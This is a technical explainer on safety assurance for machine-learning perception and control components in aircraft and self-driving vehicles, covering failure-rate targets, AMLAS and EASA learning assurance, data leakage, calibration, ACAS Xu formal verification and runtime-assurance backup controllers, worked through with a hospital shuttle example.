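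More severe failures also need more analysis. The FAA's *AC 25.1309 1B*, the American guidance, treats the depth of analysis separately for minor failures, major failures and the two worst classes. The numerical limits depend on the kind of operation too. Under EASA's rules for aircraft that take off vertically, such as air taxis, the limit of 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic failures applies to one category of aircraft, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness.

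Outside aviation, the usual starting point is IEC 61508, a general standard for electrical and electronic safety equipment, and several industries have modelled their own standards on it. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for a safety function, such as stopping a machine when someone opens its guard.

| Level | Functions needed at most once a year: dangerous failures per demand | Functions needed more often: dangerous failures per hour |
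|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Reading the wrong column can greatly overstate how safe a function is. A function that fails once in 50,000 demands is within SIL 4 if a demand comes once a year. If a demand comes every hour, the same function fails dangerously once every 50,000 hours, which is too often even for SIL 1.

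### Why conventional software has no failure rate

Aviation applies these numbers only to hardware, such as a pump, which wears out at random. Software does not wear out. Any error in a program has been there since someone wrote it, and the same input in the same state will trigger it every time. As Pai explains, the software standards deliberately avoid failure probabilities and require rigour in development instead. DO-178C sets 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D, and the assessment then treats a program that met its objectives as if it had no errors left. Using a failure probability would also have been impractical because, as Butler and Finelli showed, nobody could have tested software for long enough to confirm a rate of 10⁻⁹.

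A trained network whose numbers no longer change is just as deterministic as a program. Pai nevertheless argues that it can have a failure probability, because the inputs arrive at random even though the answers do not. The probability is the sum, over every possible input x, of the chance that x occurs, counting only the inputs that the model gets wrong:

P(failure) = Σ 1(x) · P(x)

Here 1(x) equals 1 if the answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right.

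The same formula would work for a conventional program with a bug in it, but conventional programs and learned models deserve different treatment because their developers can make different claims. After a rigorous process, programmers can say that they have looked hard for errors and know of none remaining. The developers of a pedestrian detector know that errors remain and have usually measured the error rate, so a safety assessment that assumed no errors would contradict their own test report.

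EASA therefore wants both rigorous development and performance figures that cautiously estimate how often each kind of failure will occur. It concedes that connecting the probabilities of machine learning with those of safety analysis is hard and needs more research. Any such figure holds only for the place and season that P(x) describes, and writing it with an exponent makes it look more certain than it is. Whether anyone can prove that a system meets such a target is a separate problem.

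### Four ways to choose the target

In industries without a severity table to set the acceptable failure rate, builders and regulators argue from four different principles, which can lead to very different rates.

The advantage of an absolute limit, such as 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, is that everyone knows it in advance and a builder cannot bargain over it. But somebody has to pick the number, and a strict limit can keep out a system safer than the one in use.

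British law requires an employer to make risk as low as reasonably practicable, which means reducing it until the cost of the next improvement would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Guidance from the Health and Safety Executive, the UK's safety regulator, adds limits. It treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable for a member of the public, and a risk below 1 in a million as needing little further attention. The legal requirement keeps pressure on builders who could make their systems safer at little cost. It is hard to apply to learned components, though, because collecting images for another month nearly always helps a little, so there is no obvious point at which to stop.

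A third approach requires the new system to be at least as safe as the one it replaces. French railways have long worked on this basis, and EASA adopts it for machine learning, where the risk should be no higher than with an equivalent traditional system. The builder can look up the baseline instead of debating it, if there is one. The shuttle has no single baseline, because it might replace a bus, a taxi or a walk, and these have very different safety records.

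Most people compare a self-driving vehicle with a human driver. In the United States in 2023, road crashes killed about 1.26 people per 100 million miles driven. At an average speed of 30 miles an hour, that is about 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of driving. Just under a fifth of the dead were pedestrians, which gives about 7 × 10⁻⁸ pedestrian deaths per hour. Suppose the shuttle is allowed 10⁻⁷ harmful misses per hour and each one kills a pedestrian. Its death rate would be about a quarter of the human drivers' rate for all road deaths, but about one and a half times their rate for pedestrian deaths.

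The average driver is also a low standard. The American figures include drivers who were drunk, asleep or on the phone, and drunk drivers alone are involved in about 30 percent of the deaths. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a stricter standard, safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". Nobody publishes crash statistics for such drivers, so this standard is harder to quantify. For the shuttle, the fair comparison is probably a professional bus driver on the same street.

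### The case for deploying early

Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation argued in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) that waiting for self-driving cars to be nearly perfect would lead to more deaths. They compared allowing the cars on the road once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. They tested these policies under many different assumptions about the future. The 10 percent policy saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios, and hundreds of thousands more in some.

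The argument for early release is hard to dismiss, because deaths that occur while a regulator waits matter as much as deaths caused by self-driving cars. But its strength depends on what happens after release. If car crashes kill 40,000 people a year in the United States, and self-driving cars take over a tenth of the driving and are 10 percent safer, they save about 400 lives in the first year. Saving the large totals of lives requires a fleet that grows and keeps improving for decades. A few widely reported deaths could stop that growth, in which case early release, like waiting, would lead to avoidable deaths.

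Critics also ask who bears the risk. The 10 percent is an average, so it could hold even if the cars were much safer for their passengers but more dangerous for people in wheelchairs, who seldom appear in the training images. Those people gain nothing from the ride and were never asked to accept the risk. Supporters can reply that they were never asked to accept the risk from human drivers either. That is true, but it does not justify moving risk from passengers to pedestrians. A builder can avoid this by setting a separate limit for each group, which on a route to a hospital would obviously include wheelchair users.

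The case for early release is also much weaker outside road traffic. Commercial jets already have so few fatal accidents that delaying a new learned component by several years would lead to few additional deaths, if any. The shuttle would mostly replace buses and walking, so the average car driver's record is barely relevant to it.

### From the shuttle's target to the camera's

Suppose the town allows the shuttle at most 10⁻⁷ harmful misses an hour. The shuttle meets an average of one conflict an hour, where a conflict is a situation in which it will hit a pedestrian unless it brakes. To be cautious, the builder counts every missed conflict as harmful, so the shuttle may miss at most one conflict in 10 million (10⁻⁷).

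The camera model misses the pedestrian in one conflict out of 1,000. The calculation for the whole shuttle is:

conflicts per hour × share the camera misses × share of those that everything else also misses ≤ 10⁻⁷

With the numbers filled in, 1 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷, so the rest of the system has to supply a factor of 10,000. Improving the camera model tenfold would be a large gain, but the rest of the system would still have to supply a factor of 1,000.

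The last share in the formula concerns only the conflicts that the camera has already missed, so a builder who used a second sensor's overall miss rate there could badly underestimate how often the shuttle fails. A laser scanner that misses one pedestrian in 10,000 overall may miss one in ten of those the camera missed if heavy rain blinds both sensors. The shuttle then fails in one conflict out of 10,000, a thousand times more often than the town allows.

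The conflict rate matters just as much, and it is often a guess. If visiting hours bring ten conflicts an hour, the required factor rises to 100,000. A fence or a lower speed reduces the conflict rate and therefore the required factor, and may well be the cheapest way to improve safety. Builders working on a model tend to forget that they can also reduce how often they need it.

### Errors per image, per pedestrian and per hour

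The camera's figure of one in 1,000 is a rate per conflict, not per image. Suppose the camera takes 20 images between the moment a pedestrian comes into view and the last moment the shuttle can brake. The shuttle fails to brake only if the model misses her in all 20. Suppose also that the model misses one pedestrian in 1,000 in every image, such as someone in dark clothes against a low sun, and misses everyone else at random in 5 percent of images. The team then retrains the model and cuts the random misses to 1 percent.

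| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Images in which the model misses the pedestrian | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| Pedestrians whom it misses in all 20 images | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Missed pedestrians per hour | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Factor that the rest of the system must supply | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The error rate per image has fallen by almost four-fifths, but the shuttle is no safer. The random misses never mattered, because the chance of 20 in a row was negligible from the start. The danger comes from the pedestrians whom the model misses in every image, and they hardly affect the error rate per image. A team that reports only this rate can improve its results for years while the model still misses the same pedestrians.

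Averages can similarly hide a few large errors in models that output a number, such as an aircraft's distance from the runway centreline. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a master's thesis written with Leonardo Helicopters, proposes measuring how often the error exceeds a set threshold, which shows large errors clearly. The thesis leaves converting that rate into a failure probability per flight hour to future work.

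Pai carries the translation from system to image all the way through for the aircraft braking system. The limit for a minor failure is 10⁻³ per flight hour, and the earlier assessment had given missed signs a share of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An average flight meets two no-entry signs, so Pai works with half of that, 2 × 10⁻⁴ for each taxi operation. The network examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the software confirms the sign if the network has found it in at least six. The system therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If p is the chance of a miss in one image and the misses are independent, the chance of failure is:

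P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result equals 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124, and Pai rounds this down to a requirement of 0.1. A network that misses the sign in one image in ten would meet this requirement.

A miss rate of 0.1 per image is too lenient if the misses are not independent, and Pai says they aren't. If the network either finds a given sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12, the system misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the allowed rate. To meet the target, the network would then need a miss rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per image.

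Pai defends the formula by saying that it only sets requirements, and that developers must verify all of them on real image sequences, including the limit on missed signs. This works if developers test whole signs. If they run short of time and check only the rate per image, they will have verified the wrong number. Pai also leaves false detections for later work and admits that the requirements are too optimistic without them.

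The choice of unit also determines how much test data the team needs. Pai calculates that 26,393 independent samples are enough to estimate the miss rate to within 0.012, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger error. At 12 images per approach, a team that counts each image as a sample would reach that number after about 2,200 approaches. If the model either succeeds on every image from an approach or fails on all of them, the team needs 26,393 approaches.

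## Building and verifying the model

The hospital shuttle's camera model must miss no more than one conflict in 1,000. Meeting that limit takes several steps, from writing the model's requirements to loading the finished model onto the vehicle's computer, and a mistake in an early step can go unnoticed in every later check. For example, if the people who label the images overlook pedestrians in dark clothes, the test will count the model as correct when it overlooks them too.

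### AMLAS and the W-shaped process

Two published procedures cover these steps. One, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), comes from the University of York and has six stages. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains it using a stop-sign detector. In each stage, the team adds to a written argument that the component is safe, giving a claim, the assumptions behind it and the evidence. If the tests in stage 5 show that the component performs poorly in fog, for example, the team goes back to the requirements or the data.

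EASA's approach, called learning assurance, is the planned work that shows, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process and that the model performs well enough on new inputs. Engineers usually draw a conventional project as a V. Requirements run down the left side until they become code, and tests run up the right side, each checking the requirement directly across from it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* how EASA added a second V, covering the data and the model's training and validation, to form a W.

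| Step | AMLAS stage | What EASA's guidance asks for | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements for the model | 1, 2 | Suitable performance metrics | The requirements and the results of validating them |
| Data and labels | 3 | Complete, correct and correctly labelled data | Reasons for the data requirements, a log of how the data were made, results of data checks |
| Training | 4 | A trail from each version of the model to its data and training run | Development log, internal test results |
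| Verification | 5 | Independent test data, generalisation bounds, robustness | Test results, proofs, reasons why the test data are sufficient |
| Conversion to the onboard computer | 6 | No loss of performance between the trained and the onboard model | Exact description of the model, comparison of the two versions, integration tests |

A team can use both, because AMLAS organises the argument and the W-shaped process organises the development.

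### Requirements that a test can measure

Paterson and colleagues start with the number of stop signs a careful and competent driver would miss in 1,000 miles. They then work out how many signs the car passes, how many video frames show each one and how much distance the car needs to stop. This gives them three requirements for the detector. It must find a stop sign on the planned path in 95 percent of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. It may report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1 percent of frames, and it must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

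At 30 frames a second, a false detection in 1 percent of frames produces 18 false signs a minute. The requirement therefore makes sense only if a later component ignores signs that appear in one frame and vanish in the next. That component would not filter out an advertising board that looks like a stop sign, because the board can be misread in many consecutive frames.

Stage 2 turns these requirements into quantities that developers can compute from labelled images. The example uses mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many real signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well its boxes fit the signs. The detector must score at least 0.90. Developers measure a box's fit by dividing the area of its overlap with the true box by the total area the two boxes cover.

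A limit on distance error can lose its meaning when it is turned into a test of how well a detector's box fits a sign. If the sign is 20 by 20 pixels and the detector draws a 19 by 19 pixel box inside it, the fit is 361/400, or 0.90, which is very good by the usual standards. But a car that judged distance from the size of the box would place a sign 80 metres away at about 84 metres, more than three times the permitted error. Paterson and colleagues tell developers to show that a box that fails the test of fit also breaks the distance limit, but for safety they need to show that every box that breaks the distance limit fails the test of fit.

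AMLAS offers two ways to catch such a mistake. Experts can review the translated requirements, or the team can simulate a car whose detector meets the requirements and see whether the car still stops. The simulation is more convincing if the simulated detector makes as many errors as the requirements allow, at the worst moments.

### Choosing the data and labelling them

AMLAS requires the data to be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. Relevant data come from the kind of camera the model will use and the kind of place where it will operate. Accurate data have the right labels, balanced data contain enough examples of each kind of object, and complete data cover the conditions in the operational design domain.

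Completeness is the hardest to achieve. In the stop-sign example, the team lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign, but leaves out snow. Completeness requires images of every combination of these levels that can occur. There are up to 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations, so 100 images of each would come to as many as 172,800 images of stop signs alone.

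EASA managed a research project, MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), on how applicants could meet such objectives. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out over two years, according to EASA. They studied three cases: speech recognition for air traffic control, collision avoidance for drones and aircraft inspection from images. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) summarises the findings. To estimate how complete or representative a data set is, developers need to know the exact extent and distribution of the phenomena it should cover, which they often don't. The shuttle's builder could at least count the wheelchair users on the route for a few weeks before deciding how many images of them to collect.

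Real projects start with whatever data exist. In the AMLAS example, the images come from Germany and from a different camera, so the team compares the two cameras and removes images with signs that British roads don't have. There are too few images of heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic ones. These repairs are sensible, but simulated rain may differ from real rain, so the few real images of heavy rain are more useful for verification than for training.

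Labellers need rules for doubtful cases. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of skin images that at least three experts must check and should label as cancerous if in doubt. If the shuttle's labellers followed the same rule, they would label every vague shape as a pedestrian. The shuttle would then miss fewer pedestrians but do more of the hard braking that injures frail passengers. The builder should choose the rule from the hazard analysis and not leave the choice to the labellers.

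Checking a random sample of labels finds careless errors, but not errors that every labeller makes because a pedestrian is invisible in the photograph. A laser scanner recording alongside the camera can reveal some of these errors because it works in the dark. Evidence can also fail to match the requirement it is meant to support. In the AMLAS example, one requirement is that boxes enclose the whole of a partly hidden stop sign, but the evidence offered is that labellers learned to label partly hidden vehicles. This may only be a mistake in an illustration, but a reviewer should check for similar mismatches in a real safety case.

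### Keeping the test data separate

AMLAS uses separate data for development, internal testing and verification. The developers train models on the development data and compare candidates on the internal test data. They do not see the verification data until they consider a model ready for release, and the people who collect the verification data work independently of them.

Leakage occurs when information from the test data gets into the training data. The simplest way to cause it is to split video frames at random. One frame of a pedestrian may then go into the training set and the next, taken a twentieth of a second later, into the test set, where the model can recognise her by her coat. Splitting by image is standard for unrelated photographs, so a team can easily make this mistake without noticing. For the shuttle, whole days and whole streets should go into one set or the other.

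Leakage can also happen when a team repeatedly uses the same test data to compare models. Suppose 100 candidate models all truly miss 5 percent of pedestrians. If the team tests them on 1,000 pedestrians and their errors are unrelated, the best candidate will seem to miss only about 3.3 percent, by luck. Real candidates tend to fail on the same images, so the effect is usually smaller, but the selected model's score is still too good. One sign of leakage is a sharp rise in the error rate on data from a street that the developers have never used.

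### Training and spurious cues

Training produces many candidate models, because it involves chance and developers try different settings. AMLAS requires developers to log these decisions and the reasons for them. In the stop-sign example, the team chooses YOLO, a widely used object detector, and starts from a network that already worked in an autonomous truck. The team then keeps a candidate that no other beats on both misses and false reports.

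Starting from an existing network saves money, but the new model may inherit unreliable associations from the old one, and it can also learn new ones. If most pedestrians in the shuttle's training images are standing at crossings, the network may come to rely on the white stripes to detect them. The internal test will not reveal this because its pedestrians are standing at crossings too. Developers can paint the stripes out of the images and see whether the detections disappear, or collect images of people stepping out between parked cars. EASA's guidance also suggests heatmaps that show which parts of an image influenced the output. A heatmap that highlights the stripes is good evidence of a problem, but one that highlights the pedestrian is weaker evidence that there is no problem.

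### Errors in slices of the data

To verify the model, the team should first calculate its error rate for each part, or slice, of the data as well as for the whole. A detector that misses 100 of 10,000 pedestrians has an overall miss rate of 1 percent. But if 50 of those pedestrians use wheelchairs and it misses 10 of them, its miss rate for wheelchair users is 20 percent.

Slices are small, so their measured error rates are uncertain. Even if the detector had found all 50 wheelchair users, its true miss rate for them could be almost 6 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence. Checking many slices can also produce false alarms. If a model misses 5 percent of signs under each of the 1,728 combinations of conditions, and each slice has 100 images, about seven slices will show 12 or more misses by chance. The team should test a suspicious slice again with fresh images before it changes anything.

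Paterson and colleagues recommend that verification data over-represent difficult but realistic cases. This is a good way to find errors, but it means the overall figure doesn't predict the error rate in service. If a model misses 10 percent of pedestrians in fog and 1 percent otherwise, its average miss rate is 3.7 percent on a test set with 30 percent fog and about 1.2 percent on a route with 2 percent fog. For the safety assessment, the team has to weight the error rate in each condition by how often that condition occurs in service.

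### Why generalisation bounds are often too loose

A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model can do on new inputs than on its training examples. EASA's guidance asks for such bounds in numbers. One of the simplest says that, except with probability δ, the two error rates differ by no more than

ε = √[(ln N + ln(2/δ)) / 2n]

where n is the number of independent training examples and N is the number of different models that the training could have produced. A small network with 13,000 adjustable numbers of 32 bits each can take 2 to the power of 416,000 forms. With a million examples and δ = 0.001, ε comes to 0.38, so a network with no errors in training could still be wrong on 38 percent of new inputs. For a network with 10 million numbers, ε is about 10.5, or 1,050 percent. An error rate can't exceed 100 percent, so this bound is no information at all. Bringing it down to one percentage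 point would take more than a trillion examples.

The bound is loose because it must hold for every model that training could have produced, including those that merely memorise the examples. If the team fixes the model and then tests it on fresh data, N is 1. For a margin of 0.012, the formula then gives the 26,393 samples that Pai calculated for the taxiing aircraft. Researchers have found tighter bounds that account for how simple the trained network is, but for large perception models an independent test usually gives a much smaller margin.

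All these calculations assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the examples, but inputs from the first snowfall of the winter do not. According to *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation*, critics of learning assurance accept the general process but argue that developers can meet some of EASA's objectives only by experiment and can't verify others at all.

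### Robustness tests

To test robustness, developers change a condition such as fog in steps and record the level at which the model stops meeting its requirement. In an illustrative AMLAS plot, the stop-sign detector falls below its required score of 0.90 once simulated fog passes a level of 0.5. A tool called DeepCert can also prove that fog below a certain level won't make the model misclassify any image in the verification set.

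Paterson and colleagues argue that the detector is robust enough if 0.5 is more fog than the vehicle will normally meet. Applying this test requires knowing how much fog on a real road 0.5 represents. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so if the simulation whitens the whole picture evenly, its scale may not correspond to any visibility in metres. Testing one condition at a time also misses combinations, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and low light, so the AMLAS team asks experts which combinations trouble human drivers or earlier autonomous systems.

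MLEAP found that the publicly available tools and methods for developing AI systems were still hard to use in practice. A developer should run the verification tool on a network of the intended size before promising a particular robustness proof in a project plan.

### Calibration can fail in a slice

The shuttle may brake more gently or harder depending on the model's confidence, so the confidence has to be accurate. Developers check this by grouping outputs with similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with the share of its outputs that are correct. The expected calibration error is the average difference between the two, weighted by group size.

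A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a single number before converting them into confidences. Developers choose the number using data held out from training. The method takes little computation and doesn't change the model's first choice, but a single number can't correct confidence errors that differ between conditions.

| Detections with 99% confidence | Number | Correct | Share correct |
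|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 9,500 | 9,443 | 99.4% |
| Dusk | 500 | 457 | 91.4% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,900 | 99.0% |

This model has an overall calibration error of zero, but at dusk it is wrong almost nine times as often as its confidence implies. Balanced training data can also make confidence scores misleading. If half of the training images contain a pedestrian but only one in 50 images on the road does, the model will tend to be too confident that it sees one. If the detector proposes no box for a pedestrian, that pedestrian gets no confidence score at all. The system also needs a separate detector during operation to identify inputs unlike any in the training data.

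### What formal verification proved for ACAS Xu

A formal proof covers every input in a stated range, not only the inputs that someone tested. The best-known example concerns ACAS Xu, the drone version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. A research prototype replaced its lookup table, which takes up more than 2 gigabytes, with 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified these networks in *Reluplex*.

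Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, the direction in which it lies, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The network gives five scores, one each for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the option with the lowest score becomes the advice. Six layers of 50 units each connect the inputs to the outputs, with about 13,000 adjustable numbers in all. Each of the 45 networks covers a different combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same height.

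Under one property, the network must never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and flying towards the drone. To prove this, the tool searches for a counterexample, an input that fits the description and produces the forbidden advice. Each of the 300 units outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Once the tool has settled which case applies to each unit, the whole network is a linear function, and standard methods can decide whether a counterexample exists. But 300 units with two cases each give 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The tool, also called Reluplex, avoids most of them because many units can be in only one case for the inputs in question, and it considers the two cases separately for the other units only when it has to.

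Katz and colleagues proved this property for all 42 networks they tried it on. Another property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The tool proved it for 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four. For a third property, which restricts the advice when the aircraft are far apart in height, the tool found a counterexample, a set of inputs that produced prohibited advice and that testers could have missed for years.

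The proofs do not show that a drone following the advice avoids every collision, because that also depends on how the drone flies, how accurate its sensors are and whether the list of properties is complete. Still, few other results for a learned component come as close to what engineers expect from conventional software.

Later tools are much faster on these networks and can handle image networks with millions of adjustable numbers. But for images, they usually prove only that small changes to one particular picture do not change the answer. Paterson and colleagues judge that even these proofs do not yet scale to many of the networks industry uses. The main obstacle is that an engineer can define "directly ahead and approaching" as ranges of five physical quantities but has no such definition of a pedestrian, and faster computers would not change that.

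### Moving the model to the onboard computer

Developers train a model on large computers with software that changes every few months. The vehicle needs a version that runs on small, certified hardware, often with less precise numbers. The order of operations can change the result. In ordinary 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 1 + 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ gives 0 if the computer works from left to right and 1 if it does the subtraction first. A signed 8-bit integer cannot exceed 127, so adding 1 to 127 overflows unless someone has specified what should happen instead.

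One solution is to repeat the entire verification on the onboard version. Another is to reproduce every operation of the training software exactly, which takes a great deal of work and is valid for only one version of that software. In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) propose a compromise in which developers first write an exact description of the model that does not depend on the training software. They then calculate how far the onboard model may differ from the trained one without breaking any requirement.

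Suppose a model that estimates the distance to a runway may be wrong by at most 10 metres, and the trained version is never wrong by more than 8 metres on the test data. If the version converted to run onboard differs from the trained one by at most 2 metres on each test image, its error on those images cannot exceed 10 metres. For a classifier, the developers compare scores. If conversion can shift each score by up to 0.01, it cannot change the answer where the winning score leads by more than 0.02. The developers count every correct test image with a smaller lead as one the converted model might get wrong.

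Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail in the description. The first gives only the mathematics. The second adds the type of number, the third adds the order of every operation, and the fourth adds the hardware that carries them out, so that both versions agree to the last bit. More detail takes more work but leaves more of the 10 metres for the model's own errors. In several industrial cases, they found that a converted model could still meet its requirements with less precise numbers.

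The comparison covers only the test images, and the two versions may differ more on others. Software around the model can also introduce errors, for instance if the onboard computer shrinks the camera image by a different method. The draft aviation standard for learned components therefore treats the model and its data processing as a single unit. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that developers can confirm the match only after integrating the model into the complete software or system. The same problem affects the ACAS Xu proofs, because a proof about exact numbers does not automatically hold for a program that rounds them.

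### End-to-end driving models

Some developers of self-driving cars train one large model that takes in camera images and outputs the steering and braking, or the path to follow. Its parts learn together, so they can pass on information that an engineer would not have thought to include in a list of detected objects. But the model may never produce an output that means "stop sign", so the team cannot require it to find the sign in 95 percent of frames and can only require that the car stop.

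Imrie and colleagues describe a similar loss in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. In their example, the model fully controls a small simulated vehicle, which must reach its destination with a probability of at least 0.6 and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. The team applies these whole-vehicle requirements to the model unchanged because there is no smaller part to assign them to. If the model controlled only the steering, its requirements would overlap less with the vehicle's.

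Verifying a model that drives takes more work than verifying one that only detects objects. The team can test a detector on recorded video, but once a driving model brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the rest of the recording no longer shows what the car would encounter. The team therefore has to test the driving model on a real road or in a simulator that responds to its actions. It also has to judge whole sequences of actions, since no single steering angle is right or wrong by itself. When the car fails to stop at a sign, nobody can easily tell whether the model failed to detect the sign or detected it and output the wrong action.

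Developers can train such a model to report the pedestrians and signs it detects as an additional output. This helps with diagnosis, but the driving may not depend on that output, so a correct list of pedestrians does not prove the car will brake for them.

### Where the technical standards stand

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to produce an aviation standard for learned components (ARP6983 in the United States, ED-324 in Europe). Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reports that a first SAE ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments, and gives June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft and now gives a target of 31 December 2026.

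The first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed after training, and only up to assurance level C. The committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. The first issue excludes information security and human factors, and leaves reinforcement learning to a later issue. EASA included reinforcement learning in the proposed third issue of its own guidance, but *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, September 2026) described the agency as still moving towards formal requirements.

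Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about the standard's emphasis on the development process. The agency would rather see evidence about the finished model, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in input and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. This concern is reasonable, since a team can follow every step and still produce a poor model. But an approver also needs records of the process, because a good test result means little unless they show that no test data leaked into the training.

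In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers the safety of AI components in road vehicles from development through use. As a publicly available specification, it ranks below a full international standard, and ISO must convert or withdraw it within six years. SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026) describes methods for checking AI components during development and contains no mandatory requirements.

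### Two aviation examples at levels D and C

Collins Aerospace has taken a small neural network much of the way through this process. The network recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot and replaces an algorithm that needed much more computing. The network is at level D because the pilot decides whether to follow its recommendation. Collins gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its operational design domain, and its training data and process, along with test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how the company could show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, give no error rates, so outsiders can't judge the network's performance from their account.

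The altitude network avoids most of the difficulties of a camera model. Its developers can run the old algorithm to get the right answer for any input, so they need no human labellers and can fill every gap in the data. The ACAS Xu networks have the same advantage.

Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) describe in *Runway Sign Classifier* a system that reads airport signs from camera images. They first developed it to meet the objectives of level D, then upgraded it to level C. For the upgrade, they added stricter data management and used two different neural networks side by side, so that the system no longer depended on either one alone.

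## Designing the system so that a model error does not cause harm

Even after every check in development, the shuttle's camera model may miss one conflict in 1,000, while the town allows the whole shuttle to miss only one in 10 million. Designers therefore have to assume that the model will make errors and build the rest of the system so that those errors do no harm. They can limit the model's commands, watch for inputs unlike its training data, add a different kind of sensor and let a simpler controller overrule the model. Most of these measures need a safe state, a condition the system can enter after a failure without harming anyone.

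### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021).

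Engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance. A primary controller operates the system, a monitor checks it, and a backup controller takes over when necessary. The F-16's primary controller was a human, but a primary controller could equally contain a neural network. In the best-known form, the Simplex architecture, control switches completely from the primary to the backup. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the backup can be less capable than the primary. It only has to keep the system safe and be simple enough to verify. The shuttle's backup could be a short program that keeps the shuttle in its lane and brakes.

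Ten times a second, the shuttle would go through these steps:

1. The primary controller, which includes the camera model, proposes a command, such as "hold 25 km/h".
2. The monitor predicts the shuttle's position and speed a tenth of a second later if it follows the command.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup could still stop the shuttle in time from there.
4. If it could, the command goes through unchanged. If not, the backup brakes.

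*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes this rule as a formula, where u is the command that reaches the vehicle:

u = u(primary) if the predicted next state is in S, otherwise u = u(backup)

S contains every combination of position and speed from which the backup can still prevent a collision. It excludes many situations in which no collision has happened yet but the backup can no longer prevent one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car heading towards a wall two feet away at 100 miles an hour.

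For the shuttle, the backup can still stop in time if the distance d to the nearest obstacle satisfies

d ≥ v·t + v²/2a

where v is the speed, a the braking deceleration and t the delay before the brakes act. At 25 km/h (6.9 metres a second), with a deceleration of 2.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.6 seconds, the shuttle needs 4.2 + 9.6 = 13.8 metres. On wet leaves the deceleration may be only 1.5 m/s², and then it needs 20.2 metres. A monitor that assumed a dry road would switch over 6 metres too late, and the shuttle would hit the pedestrian at about 16 km/h. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a safety guarantee becomes invalid when the real vehicle differs significantly from the model behind it. The builder should therefore use the worst road surface that the operational design domain allows, even though the shuttle will then brake earlier than necessary on dry days.

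A formula this simple rarely exists for an aircraft. The monitor can instead simulate the recovery manoeuvre in every cycle and switch over when the simulated path comes too close to the ground. This is easier than calculating S in advance, but the prediction becomes less reliable the further ahead the monitor simulates.

Designers also choose when the system switches back from the backup to the primary. A latched system stays with the backup until it meets a stated release condition, such as an operator's consent. An unlatched one returns to the primary as soon as the danger has passed, which causes less delay but could make the shuttle repeatedly lurch forward and brake in front of the same pedestrian.

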